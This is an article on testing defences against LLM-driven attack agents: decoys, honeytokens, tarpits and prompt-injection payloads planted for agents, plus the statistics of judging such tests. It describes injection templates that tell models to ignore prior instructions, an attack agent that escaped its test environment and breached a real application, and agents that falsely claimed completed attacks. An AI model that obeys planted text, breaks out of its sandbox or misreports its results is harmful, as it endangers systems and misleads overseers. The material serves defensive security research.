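# Testing defences against LLM attack agents without access to the attacker's model: from single responses to whole attacks

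## LLM attack agents, the defences against them, and what a black-box test can see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is an LLM that other software connects to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a network scanner, and runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. An attack agent is an agent whose task is to break into a computer system. Since late 2024, security researchers have built defences specifically against attack agents. These defences place text for the agent to read in the systems an attacker visits, such as a fake password, a false version number or a passage that makes the agent stop. Defenders don't know which model will read this text, so they have to test their defences on substitute attack agents.

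### How an attack agent works

An attack agent consists of a backend model and a harness. The backend model is the LLM that makes the decisions. The harness is the software around it, which supplies the instructions, tools, memory and isolation from the rest of the machine. A defence always faces a pairing, meaning one backend model in one harness.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, divide the agent's work into three repeating steps. The agent plans its next action from what it knows so far, carries out the action through a tool, and analyses the response. The loop ends when the agent reaches its objective or runs out of its allotted steps or time.

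In a harmless example, someone asks an agent to list the software running on a test machine. The model first requests a port scan, and the harness runs it and returns the result, which shows one open port. The model then requests a connection to that port, and the machine responds with its banner, a line of text giving the server's name and version. The harness adds the banner to the model's next input, and nothing in the loop checks whether it is true. The model may then look up what is known about the version if it is old, or move on to the next machine if it is current.

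These defences rely on the fact that the owner of the machine writes its banner. Pasquini and colleagues model the attacker as an agent A with an objective, which turns the environment at step t, env(t), into env(t+1). The defender cannot alter A and can only doctor the part of env(t) that the defender controls.

The banner reaches the model through the harness, though, and the harness can change what it passes on. Li, Qiu and colleagues, in *WebCloak*, studied scraping agents, which copy content from websites in bulk, and found that they often do not give the model the raw page. The pages averaged 332,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text), more than the 128,000 or 200,000 that the models they cite could take in at once. An ordinary parser first cut each page down, sometimes to about 1,000 tokens. A sentence planted in the discarded part never reaches the model.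 Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, describe other harnesses that mask passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, or that cut off commands that run too long.

Memory adds a further filter because a long attack produces more text than fits in the model's context, so the harness has to drop or condense some of it. ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that real intruders began using in 2026, keeps its memory outside the model. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese account of Microsoft's analysis, describes its planner, worker and reporter agents. The planner consults a shared graph of findings and issues short orders. The workers carry out those orders with attack tools and write what they find back into the graph, and the reporter documents the result. By that account, a line a worker reads can affect the plan only if the worker records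 something about it.

### What the defences do

The oldest kind of defence detects intruders, using decoys or honeytokens. A decoy is a fake service, file or machine that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, and a honeytoken is a fake credential that reveals the intruder when it is later used. Mantis, built by Pasquini and colleagues in 2024, uses decoys such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. It adds a payload to the decoy's reply only after a visitor exploits the decoy, because exploiting it is fair evidence of bad intent. A payload is the text or object that a defender plants for an agent to read.

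Misdirection, by contrast, needs no alarm. The agent keeps running on false information and overlooks the real asset or wastes its effort on a worthless one. WebCloak, an example from outside network intrusion, rewrites a page's underlying code with random names so that the scraper's parser cannot find the images, while a small script restores the normal appearance for human visitors. It also scatters text through the page, invisible to people, to mislead any model that gets past the first layer. On a test set of 237 saved pages from 50 popular sites, the recall of leading scraping agents (the share of the target images they retrieved) fell from 88.7% to 0%. Li and colleagues limit the claim to novice and intermediate attackers who want to scrape cheaply. They tested attackers who knew about WebCloak and refined their prompts, but they assume that nobody will go to the expense of rebuilding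 the agent's parser, so the result does not cover an attacker who does.

Some payloads are meant to end or stall the agent's run. Many rely on prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction and follows. Others need no instruction. For example, a "fake win" is false evidence that the agent has already reached its objective, which gives it a reason to stop. A tarpit keeps the agent in a loop of pointless actions, which runs up its operator's bill. Mantis also has an active mode that induces the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues consider such counterattacks not generally applicable because they amount to hacking back.

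*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses decoys and honeytokens only to confirm that a visitor is an attacker. A router then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. From then on, the defence no longer depends on what the agent believes, because even a successful exploit affects only the copy. The weak point is the time before confirmation, when requests still reach the real system.

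### What "black-box" means

The defender does not know the attacker's backend model, its instructions or its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). According to Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, during a real attack the defender can observe only the network requests that reach the target and the commands the agent runs there if it gets in. The defender cannot see the agent's conversation with its harness, which takes place on the attacker's side.

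A tester sees more than a defender does in a real attack. The tester picks a stand-in model, reaches it through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a company's servers) or runs it on local hardware, puts it in a harness and points it at a test system. The tester can then log every input and action. The test is still black-box if it relies only on those inputs and on observable behaviour, not on the model's weights, instructions or internal state, which a defender won't have during a real attack.

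The log does not show why an agent left. If an agent connects to a decoy, reads the payload and leaves, it may have followed the payload or recognised the trap. The API provider may also have built the model to refuse attacks, in which case the agent might have stopped on an undefended machine too. This last possibility matters because attackers can avoid such refusals by using a different model. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), citing Microsoft's analysis, reports that ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open models altered to remove their safeguards.

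The number of possible attackers is also large. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* names six model families that ARTEX can connect to (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi). Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX in circulation. That makes more than 780 combinations of variant and model family from a single framework. Many variants are probably translations or rebranded copies, so fewer combinations matter than this count suggests, but each family contains several models and each operator can write new instructions, which adds more. @IT describes a feature that switches ARTEX to another provider when one provider's quota runs out, so the combination can change during an attack.

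Defenders can recover some of the missing information, such as which model the attacker is using. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built decoy services that require a visitor to write something, such as a change record, before they release a credential, and then compared the writing with samples from known models. Where the service's protocol also included a request for the model's name, they used the answer if it looked valid. The method identified the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases on two such services, and in a separate experiment it identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. This helps a defender decide which stand-ins to test next. However, the method works only after contact with the attacker and only for candidates already on the list, and knowing a model's name doesn't give the defender access to its weights or instructions.

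Stand-ins are real attack agents, so testers have to contain them. In November 2026 the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that a security researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment during a benchmark evaluation and broken into an internal sales application (Help Net Security, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, 2026).

### The same technique with the roles swapped

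Most research on planted text is about how to keep an honest agent, run by a company or a private user, from obeying instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page or an email. Li and colleagues call this "agent-as-victim" and contrast it with "agent-as-attacker", where the agent works for the criminal and the website belongs to the innocent party. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the defender's options differ. The owner of an honest agent knows its model and harness and can filter its inputs, add warnings or choose a more resistant model. Against an attack agent, only the attacker can do these things, and the defender has only the planted text.

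Developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, to protect honest users. An attacker who uses such a model also gets that resistance, so the training can weaken defences that rely on injecting instructions into the attacker's agent. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues give this as a reason to build decoys that work without a successful injection. It is also a reason to report the date and the models tested with any result for a payload that relies on injection.

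### Where the defences came from

Deception as a defence is much older than LLMs. Roh and colleagues trace the idea of sending suspicious traffic to an instrumented copy of a service to 2005. They date to 2014 a related design that moves attackers into a decoy container when they try to exploit an already patched flaw. In practice, deception remained an optional extra. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, a November 2026 essay, a long-time supporter recalls that analysts saw it as one more system to maintain, and that larger companies bought most of the specialist vendors.

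Work on LLM attackers began in late 2024 with three papers. Reworr and Volkov put prompt injections into a honeypot (a decoy system that records its visitors) to make LLM agents reveal themselves. Mantis used injections to sabotage the attack, with a reported effectiveness above 95%. Heckel and Weller showed that defensive injections disrupt the workflow of attacking agents. All three relied on the model following planted text. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky widened the range to 15 techniques. Most of these exploit other weaknesses of LLMs, such as biases and limited memory, instead of using prompt injection. Their tool, CHeaT, inserts the techniques into a network automatically, and they reported that it fully protected 11 practice machines under black-box assumptions.

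### Attack agents in 2026

When those first papers appeared, LLM-driven attacks were mostly confined to research laboratories, but their reach has since grown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in early 2026 that the best models could chain nearly six times as many attack steps as the best models of 18 months before, according to FrenchWeb's *CYBER DECEPTION*. Microsoft's annual digital defence report, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of an entire simulated company network in a 32-step attack. The network had no defenders, so the test shows that the models can sustain a long attack but gives little evidence of how they would fare against defenders. According to the same report, open-weight models, which anyone can download and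 alter, are seven months behind closed ones. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that purpose-built agents outperformed most of the professional testers they competed with on a live enterprise network. Jones writes for Gray Swan, the company that ran the study with Stanford.

Criminal and state use followed quickly. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. According to the FBI, attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew the code in October, after other users had copied it more than 12,000 times. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that on 25 November Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools. They include two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon,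 the Chinese espionage group known for its intrusions into American telephone companies. In one case an agent went from searching public code for leaked passwords to stealing data from a cloud vault in five minutes.

These reports do not always separate what the agents did from what people or simple scripts did. The best-documented campaign is Storm-0940's, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Its automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The group got in with application credentials stolen from the software supplier ConnectWise, and in some attacks it had privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Huntress, a security firm that followed the intrusions, thought the orderly sweep through customer accounts looked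 like a script working from a list. A script does not read banners, and a payload written for an LLM would not affect it. In another campaign, against more than 200 organisations, the security company CrowdStrike found a human operator steering the agents at key decisions and confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of the targets.

Decoys are well suited to current attack agents. The NCSC wrote in November that agentic attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find. Microsoft recommends honeypots, tarpits, fake wins and honeytokens against ARTEX and reports that they reduced attack traffic, though it also sells a deception product. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy sensors, built to resemble the interfaces of popular language models, captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, along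 with the agents' own campaign records. The NCSC expects that the noise may not last once someone builds a framework designed for stealth. A test in which the current ARTEX touches a decoy within seconds therefore doesn't show that the decoy would catch a more selective agent.

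## Stating the claim and the measures before testing

A testable claim about a defence specifies the attackers, what they know about the defence, their time and number of attempts, the system they attack, and the effect the defence should have. "Deception stops AI hackers" is too vague for a test to refute, because if an agent gets through, a supporter can answer that it was an unusual agent, or that the deception at least slowed it down. In an invented example of a testable claim, ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reaches the customer database of a certain web application in at least 60% of undefended runs, but in fewer than 10% of runs with a certain set of decoys. Each run is limited to 25 minutes, and ARTEX gets no warning about decoys. Ten breaches in 40 defended runs would refute this claim.

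Roh and colleagues come close to this form in their test of an isolated copy of an application. Their attacker was given the address of a web application and a list of eight kinds of damage that would count, such as reading a secret file or running code on the server. It did not know the application, its flaw or any password. It was not told whether decoys were present, but its instructions warned it to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts. The ARTEX runs had a nominal limit of 20 minutes without the defence and 25 minutes with it. The defence succeeded if the attacker did none of the eight kinds of damage to the real application by the end of the run. Leaking the real secret before the router confirmed the attacker also counted as a breach, which turned one apparent success into a failure.

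Changing one part of the claim can change the result. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Rouxii, an attack agent built to notice deception, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues and in 19% without them. The number of attempts also matters. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that builds a decoy environment around the agent as it explores. They gave each attacker three runs of up to 200 tool calls per application and counted any success as a breach. Under that rule, a defence that lets through one run in ten would be breached on 27% of applications if the runs are independent (1 − 0.9³).

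### Stop, delay and detect

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe the contest as a two-player game. The defender moves first and plants payloads. The attack agent then explores and exploits the network for any number of steps, with no human to help if it gets stuck. The defender can aim to stop the agent, delay it until security staff can respond, or detect it, and each aim needs its own measurement.

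To measure whether a defence stops attacks, the tester uses the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches its objective on the real target. The tester compares this rate with the rate in control runs, which repeat the same attack without the defence. Each run has to continue until the agent finishes or uses up its budget, because an agent that abandons one lead may find another.

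Delay is the extra time to a breach compared with the control runs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues lured an agent into listing more than 2,000 files, which made all its later steps 60 times slower. Wang and colleagues use "Delay" for a different measure, the share of tool calls that the agent spends on the decoy, which was 49.9% across their four attacker models. An agent that spends half of its 200 calls on a decoy still has 100 left for the real target. Runs without a breach have no breach time, so they need a rule. If the tester leaves them out and only the quickest attacks succeed against the defence, the average time to breach falls and the defence seems to speed attackers up. Counting those runs as "longer than the limit" and comparing medians avoids this.

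Testing a claim of detection requires measuring the share of attacks that set off an alarm before the breach, the time between the alarm and the breach, and the share of legitimate sessions that set off the same alarm. A defence can detect attacks without preventing any. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a planted credential exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 runs but prevented no more thefts than ordinary hardening did. A claim to detect LLMs in particular also requires a comparison with human intruders. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had a person and several models copy the same specially prepared password and checked whether the copies differed.

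### Reading the result from the target

An attack agent's own report is poor evidence of a breach, because the defence is designed to mislead the agent. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents made 724 valid attempts to claim that they had completed the task, and 648 of those used evidence from the decoy. The benchmark's check of the real applications found no breach. In tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 defended tasks, and it had no working exploit on 20 of those 30.

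The tester should therefore judge success by what happened on the target, such as which files the intruder opened, which records left the database and which accounts changed. Roh and colleagues used a grading program inside each application, and Ghifiardi used the target's own record of data exports. The tester should also check the grader, because a broken one reports zero breaches for any defence. Roh and colleagues started fresh copies of 20 applications without an attacker and confirmed that the grader accepted the real secret and rejected the secret from the isolated copy.

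Some published measures depend on what the agent writes. The defence success rate is the share of trials in which a defence has its stated effect, which each study defines for itself. For payloads that spread false information, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues count a success once a second LLM judges that the information has entered the agent's running notes. This is a reasonable test of one response, but it does not measure what happens to the target.

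In a hypothetical run, an agent reads a false version number at step 8 and copies it into its notes. It wastes the next ten steps on an attack that could only work against that version, and sets off an alarm at step 12 by touching a decoy. It then abandons that attack, finds a real weakness and steals the database at step 40. In control runs, the same agent needs 30 steps to steal the database.

| Measure | This run | Result for the defence |
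|---|---|---|
| False information in the agent's notes | Yes | Success |
| Share of steps wasted | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Delay compared with control runs | 10 steps | Success if the time is useful |
| Alarm before the breach | 28 steps before | Success if someone responds in time |
| Database stolen | Yes | Failure |

At 15 seconds a step, the delay lasts two and a half minutes and the alarm gives the defender seven minutes to respond. Whether that is enough depends on who is watching. A tester who chooses the measure after the run can present it as a success or a failure, so testers have to choose the main measure beforehand.

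In real tests, too, a defence can look effective on one measure and not on another. Wang and colleagues compared their system with HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses an LLM to write its replies. HoneyLLMd absorbed 34.3% of the tool calls made by an attacker running on the model MiniMax M3. That attacker breached three of 15 applications with HoneyLLMd in place and two of 15 with no defence. The difference of one application may be chance, but the results give no evidence that absorbing a third of the calls protected the targets.

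### Two errors that flatter a defence

In the refusal error, the defence gets credit for a stop that the model would have made anyway. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested text planted in web pages to halt agents on harmful tasks. Without planted text, GPT-5.2 finished only 37.8% of the tasks because it refused the rest. A tester who counted every stop as a success would have scored a blank payload at 62.2%. With Gemma4, which finished 99.5% of the tasks, the same blank payload would have scored 0.5%.

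The weak-attacker error credits a defence with stopping attacks that would have failed without it. On the 11 practice machines that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues fully protected, the agent completed the initial break-in in only 14 of 33 runs without the defence, and it never broke into four of the machines. It had limited tools for gathering information and often got the syntax of its commands wrong. Since the agent failed on those four machines even without the defence, the evidence that the defence prevents break-ins comes from the other seven.

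Wang and colleagues' result is also weaker when only attacks that worked without the defence are counted. Their system allowed no breach in 60 combinations of attacker and application, but only 29 of the 60 were breached without a defence, and two of the four attackers accounted for 24 of those. Roh and colleagues make this adjustment themselves. They found no breaches in 51 valid ARTEX runs against their basic defence, which is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of up to 7.0%. That limit rises to 11.6% when only the 30 tasks on which the undefended attack had worked are counted.

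The test itself can also make an attacker weak. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with a group of agents, all 90 attempts to export data went to an address that did not exist. In another, six agents shared one computer and managed about five turns each before the three-minute limit.

Control runs reveal both errors. The tester should also set in advance a minimum success rate for the attacker against an undefended target, as Ghifiardi did at 80%. If the attacker falls short, the tester needs a stronger attacker or an easier target before the test can show that the defence prevents attacks.

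### The conditional rate

Exposure is the event that the agent reads the payload during a run. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 stop before exposure, 30 stop on exposure and 30 carry on. Counting all 70 stops gives the payload credit for refusals it did not cause. Counting 30 out of 100 holds 40 runs against it in which it never had a chance to act. The conditional rate uses only the runs that did not stop early:

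conditional rate = share stopped on exposure ÷ (1 − share stopped before exposure)

= 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

The payload therefore stopped half of the runs that reached it. Lee and colleagues use this rate as their headline figure.

The formula assumes that every run that doesn't stop early reads the payload, but when the agent chooses its own path, some runs will miss it. If 20 of the 100 runs in the example never open the file containing the payload, only 40 runs are exposed. The true rate is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, while the formula still gives 50%. The tester should log which runs read the payload and divide by the number of those runs.

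Even with the correct denominator, the runs that reach the payload are a selected group, because they are the ones the model did not refuse earlier. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are plainly criminal and 60 are ambiguous, and a payload stops 90% of exposed agents on the plainly criminal tasks and 50% on the ambiguous ones. One model refuses all the plainly criminal tasks at the start, so it meets the payload only on the ambiguous tasks and the conditional rate is 50%. Another model refuses nothing, and the payload stops 36 plainly criminal runs and 30 ambiguous ones, for a rate of 66%. The rates differ by 16 points even though the payload works equally well on both models for any given task. Lee and colleagues saw a related pattern in their most openly harmful scenarios, where many runs ended in early refusal and the few that reached the payload were the hardest to halt. The share of early stops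 should therefore appear next to the conditional rate, and comparisons between models are safest on tasks where both reach the payload.

The rate does not establish cause either. Some of the 30 runs might have stopped at that point without a payload, and only control runs can show how many. If 10% of control runs stop at the same step, the payload accounts for about 40 of the 50 percentage points. The rate also does not establish whether the halted attacks would have succeeded, so subtracting the control rate does not remove the weak-attacker error. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only to halt agents, not to prevent harm.

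### Harm to legitimate users and agents

A claim about protection needs a measure of how much the defence disrupts legitimate visitors, because a server that rejects every request also stops every attack. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues limit this disruption in the rules of their game. The defender may add text to a hidden comment in a web page but may not rename a user's files or plant anything that could confuse a legitimate user.

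Software agents working for honest users are harder to protect because they also read the hidden text. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 250 harmless web tasks. It completed 78.66% of them on clean pages and between 0.80% and 48.39% on pages with a payload, depending on the payload. The payload that disrupted these tasks least hardly stopped malicious agents.

Decoys carry the same risk. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a planted key that looked like a leak, and lost its access.

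The test traffic should resemble the system's real traffic. Roh and colleagues sent a harmless crawler through the application in 117 defended runs, and the router never classified it as a confirmed attacker. But the crawler only followed links. It did not log in, search or upload anything, and those actions look more like an attack. A legitimate visitor misclassified as a confirmed attacker would also stay in the copy, because the router never moves visitors back to the real application.

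### Rules for invalid runs

Some runs are not valid tests, for example because the application fails to start or the agent looks up the answer online. If the tester decides which runs to drop after seeing the results, the defence can look more effective than it was. Dropping the four runs with breaches, for example, would turn four breaches in 40 runs into none in 36. The tester has to set the exclusion rule before the first run and apply it equally to defended and control runs.

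In their ARTEX experiments, Roh and colleagues excluded a run if the agent tried to contact sites with exploits or security advisories, used a web-search tool, read another run's files, issued commands to the software that hosted the test, or passed work to an outside agent. With the basic defence, nine of the first 40 tasks had no valid run. One application never started, the set-up of another failed, and in the other seven tasks the agent used a web tool. None of those seven agents breached the target, so excluding their runs did not hide any failure of the defence. Even if all nine tasks were counted as breaches, the total with the defence would be nine of 40, compared with 20 of 40 in the control runs.

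Their rule was incomplete at the start. During the last experiment they twice corrected the program that looked for cheating, because it had raised false alarms, then froze it and rescored the runs. The program also missed information passing between runs. All the runs used one installation of ARTEX, which kept its records between tasks, and in 22 of 176 runs its tools returned notes from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The reduction in breaches remained when the affected tasks were excluded, but a fresh installation for each run would have prevented the problem.

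A payload that floods the agent's memory may crash its harness, which could be the effect the defender wants. The safe course is therefore to exclude a run only for causes that the defence cannot influence, keep any run that crashes after exposure to the defence, and compare the crash rate with that of the control runs. Timeouts should stay in the results for the same reason.

### What to write down before the first trial

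- Each attacker's backend model and harness, with versions, and everything its instructions tell it about decoys.
- The limits on time, steps and attempts, with any difference between defended and control runs.
- The target system and the places that hold payloads.
- One main measure, the record on the target that supplies it, and the result that would refute the claim.
- The number of runs, and the lowest success rate without the defence at which the test can show prevention.
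- How the log identifies exposure, and how to count runs that stop before it or never reach it.
- The legitimate users and agents in the test, and the largest loss of service the defender will accept.
- The grounds for excluding a run, and the treatment of crashes and timeouts.

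## Testing a single response

The easiest way to test a payload is to show it directly to a model without running an attack. In a single-response test, the model receives one input containing a payload and returns one response, which the tester scores. Because the tester makes sure that the model reads the payload, the result shows what happens after exposure, but not how often an attack agent would find the payload by itself. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested CHeaT this way before they tried it on whole machines, and they published enough detail for others to follow the procedure.

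### From payload to score

The tester first writes several payloads for each technique, because a single wording can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the technique. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues drafted and refined their payloads on GPT-4o, then tried them on other models. They left out techniques that need several steps, such as a circular trail of files, because one response cannot show an agent following the trail repeatedly.

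The next part is the framing, the text around the payload that gives the agent a reason to take it seriously. The templates present the same statement as, for example, a message from a colleague, a secret note or the conclusion of a security audit. Combining statements and templates gave 249 framed payloads.

The tester then plants the payloads in realistic data points. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues chose 17 that attack agents commonly come across, including web pages, configuration files, file names, service banners and command histories. They put each of the 249 payloads into every data point, which made 4,233 test items. A tester can therefore compare two data points using the same payloads.

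The test input should be the complete output of the tool that would have found the payload. If the payload is in a host's name, for example, the input should be the whole network scan in which that name appears. A payload shown alone will probably look more effective than it is, because the model has no other output to attend to. Complete output still favours the defender, because some real harnesses shorten it before the model reads it.

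Ayzenshteyn and colleagues collected responses using three harnesses (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) and four backend models from 2024. They ran the full published software of PentestGPT and took the system prompts of the other two from papers or from their developers. If every item went once to each of the 12 harness-model pairings, the test produced 50,796 responses. One response per item is weak evidence about any single payload, because the same model can answer the same input differently the next time. In a side experiment, some payloads that countermeasures had blocked got through when the researchers repeated the trial.

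Scoring needs a written criterion for success for each technique. For payloads that plant false information, CHeaT's judge LLM checked whether that information appeared in the agent's notes. For other payloads, it checked whether the agent behaved as intended. However, the paper's own example counts a false assurance that a machine has no flaws as successful if the agent stops. An agent can write the assurance in its notes and carry on, so the two criteria would give different success rates for the same responses.

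Testers also need a rule for counting refusals. Tracebit (2026), a company that researches decoys for AI attackers, excludes from its results any refusals, technical failures and blocks by the model's provider, so none of them counts as a successful defence. That rule doesn't suit a payload meant to make the model refuse, because it would discard the effect under test. For such a payload, it is better to give the model the same input with and without the payload and compare the two refusal rates.

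Clean inputs also show when a model's response doesn't depend on its input. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that GPT-4o, running in a simpler harness called HackingBuddy, defaulted to the same routine command whatever the context, so most payloads seemed to fail against it. A tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken this for an ability to recognise deception.

### CHeaT's results on four models from 2024

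Averaged over all techniques, data points and harnesses, the defence success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. The rate rose steeply when Ayzenshteyn and colleagues kept only the techniques and data points that had worked best:

| Techniques × data points kept | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3% | 68.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
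| Best 10 × best 10 | 86.4% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 71.4% |
| Best 5 × best 5 | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 75.8% |
| Best 3 × best 3 | 98.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 82.8% |
| Best 1 × best 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is an average over the techniques tested, so including another weak one would have lowered it. Rates for single techniques are more informative. Flooding the agent with false leads worked best, probably because one data point can hold many of them. Payloads that tried to make the agent run a planted command succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the command in 44% of cases.

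Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also concluded that the choice of data point had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The test covered 11 techniques. If the data points made no difference and every technique counted equally, dropping the worst technique could raise GPT-4o's 55.3% to 60.9% at most (55.3 × 11 ÷ 10), but the table gives 86.4%. Either the data points mattered a good deal, or the dropped technique made up more than a third of the items. Publishing the rate and the number of responses for each combination would settle such questions.

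These figures are out of date because newer models have replaced all four. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected the underlying weaknesses to last because they come from how LLMs are built and trained. They may be right, but that doesn't tell a defender whether a given payload works on a 2026 model 60% of the time or 6%.

### Framing a payload as a prompt injection

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reran their payloads inside templates that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. The templates generally lowered the success rate, though they helped payloads meant to change the agent's beliefs or objectives or to trigger a refusal. The model or its provider often recognised the template as manipulation and refused to continue, which exposed the payload. These refusals counted as failures because the payload did not have its intended effect. A defender who only wants the agent to stop might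 count some of them as successes.

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on which techniques are averaged. In a smaller experiment on GPT-4o, the injection wrapper lowered the success rate of flooding from 83% to 58% but raised that of triggering a refusal from 33% to 71%. Across the four techniques tested both ways, the mean success rate was 64% without the wrapper and 70% with it, the reverse of the general finding.

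The plain versions may last longer, because in the same experiment they held up better against two common countermeasures to prompt injection. One puts markers around text that comes from outside, and the other reminds the model of its real task. The success rate of the wrapped payloads fell from 70% to 61% with the markers and 56% with the reminder, while the rate for the plain payloads rose from 63% to 70% and 72%. Pasquini and colleagues describe growing resistance to injection, so the wrapper will probably help a tester in 2026 less than it did in this experiment.

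### Selection bias and held-out payloads

Some payloads do work better than others, so part of the gain from keeping only the best combinations is real. The rest is selection bias, because a payload can also come top by luck, and reporting the score used to select it counts that luck as effectiveness.

Suppose a tester runs 20 independent trials of each of 187 combinations (11 techniques in each of 17 data points), and every combination has a true success rate of 60%. There is a 95% chance that at least one combination will succeed in 17 or more of its trials. The tester would then report a best combination with a success rate of at least 85%, but anyone who deployed it should expect 60%.

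The remedy is a held-out set of payloads that the tester puts aside at the start and does not use for any choice. The tester writes and refines payloads on a development set, picks the best, and stops changing them. The tester then runs the chosen techniques and data points with the held-out payloads and reports that result. In the example, 100 fresh trials of the winning combination would probably succeed between 50 and 70 times, showing that the 85% was luck. If the tester revises the payloads after seeing the held-out result, the held-out payloads become development data, and the next version needs a new held-out set.

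When the payloads are split into development and held-out sets, all versions of a statement should go in the same set. In a collection like CHeaT's, one statement appears in several frames and 17 places, so a random split of the 4,233 items would put near copies of the same payload in both sets. The held-out score would then mostly confirm the development score. A claim about places the tester has not tried also needs held-out places, and a claim about unknown attackers needs held-out models.

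CHeaT's test partly meets the last of these conditions. The payloads had higher average success rates against the three models that played no part in drafting them than against GPT-4o, which did, so there is no sign that they worked only on GPT-4o. To make the shortlist, however, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ranked techniques and data points by their results against the most resistant of the four models, and they reported the averages from those same results. They describe no held-out set.

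The 10 × 10 row averages thousands of responses, so luck cannot explain most of its gain. Luck could have contributed more to the 100% in the bottom row. A technique has about 23 framed payloads on average, so with three harnesses the 100% is probably based on about 70 responses per model, many of them to rewordings of the same few statements. The later tests on whole machines drew their payloads at random from the 10 × 10 shortlist.

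### Errors by the judge

A judge LLM makes it possible to score thousands of responses, but it gets some of them wrong. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If p is the true success rate, the judge reports

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

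and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, an observed success rate of 20% is corrected to (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or about 12%. In 1,000 responses, the payload worked about 118 times, and the judge correctly marked about 112 of those as successes. It also marked about 88 of the 882 failures as successes, so about 44% of the 200 reported successes are mistakes.

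The judge's errors distort low success rates the most. With the same judge, a payload that never works would appear to succeed 10% of the time. Correcting for its errors would change an observed 55% to 53% and leave an observed 68% at 68%, so a judge of this quality would hardly have changed CHeaT's averages. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their judge, though, and a worse one could have shifted the averages. Roh and colleagues' ARTEX study has a similar gap, because an LLM-assisted coder labelled how the agent treated planted secrets in a single pass and no second coder checked the labels.

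To measure the judge's accuracy, people label a sample of responses without seeing its verdicts. A small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If the judge wrongly passes 10 of 100 responses that people labelled as failures, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The corrected rate in the example could then be anywhere from 4% to 16%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. Labelling more responses by hand would narrow that range, but running more payloads would not.

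A judge can also be accurate on one model and poor on another. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that a server gives an old version number and that the number is probably bait. A judge that looks for the false version number may count this as a success, although the agent was not fooled. Models that comment on their suspicions would then appear to be fooled more often than models that don't, so the hand-labelled sample should include responses from every model and technique. Because the judge is also an LLM, text written to mislead the agent may mislead the judge too. Showing the judge the agent's reply without the original input removes some of that risk.

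Responses to some payloads can be scored without a judge. If a payload is meant to lure the agent to a decoy, a short program can check whether the next command in the response contains the decoy's address.

### Honeyquest and the traps that models name

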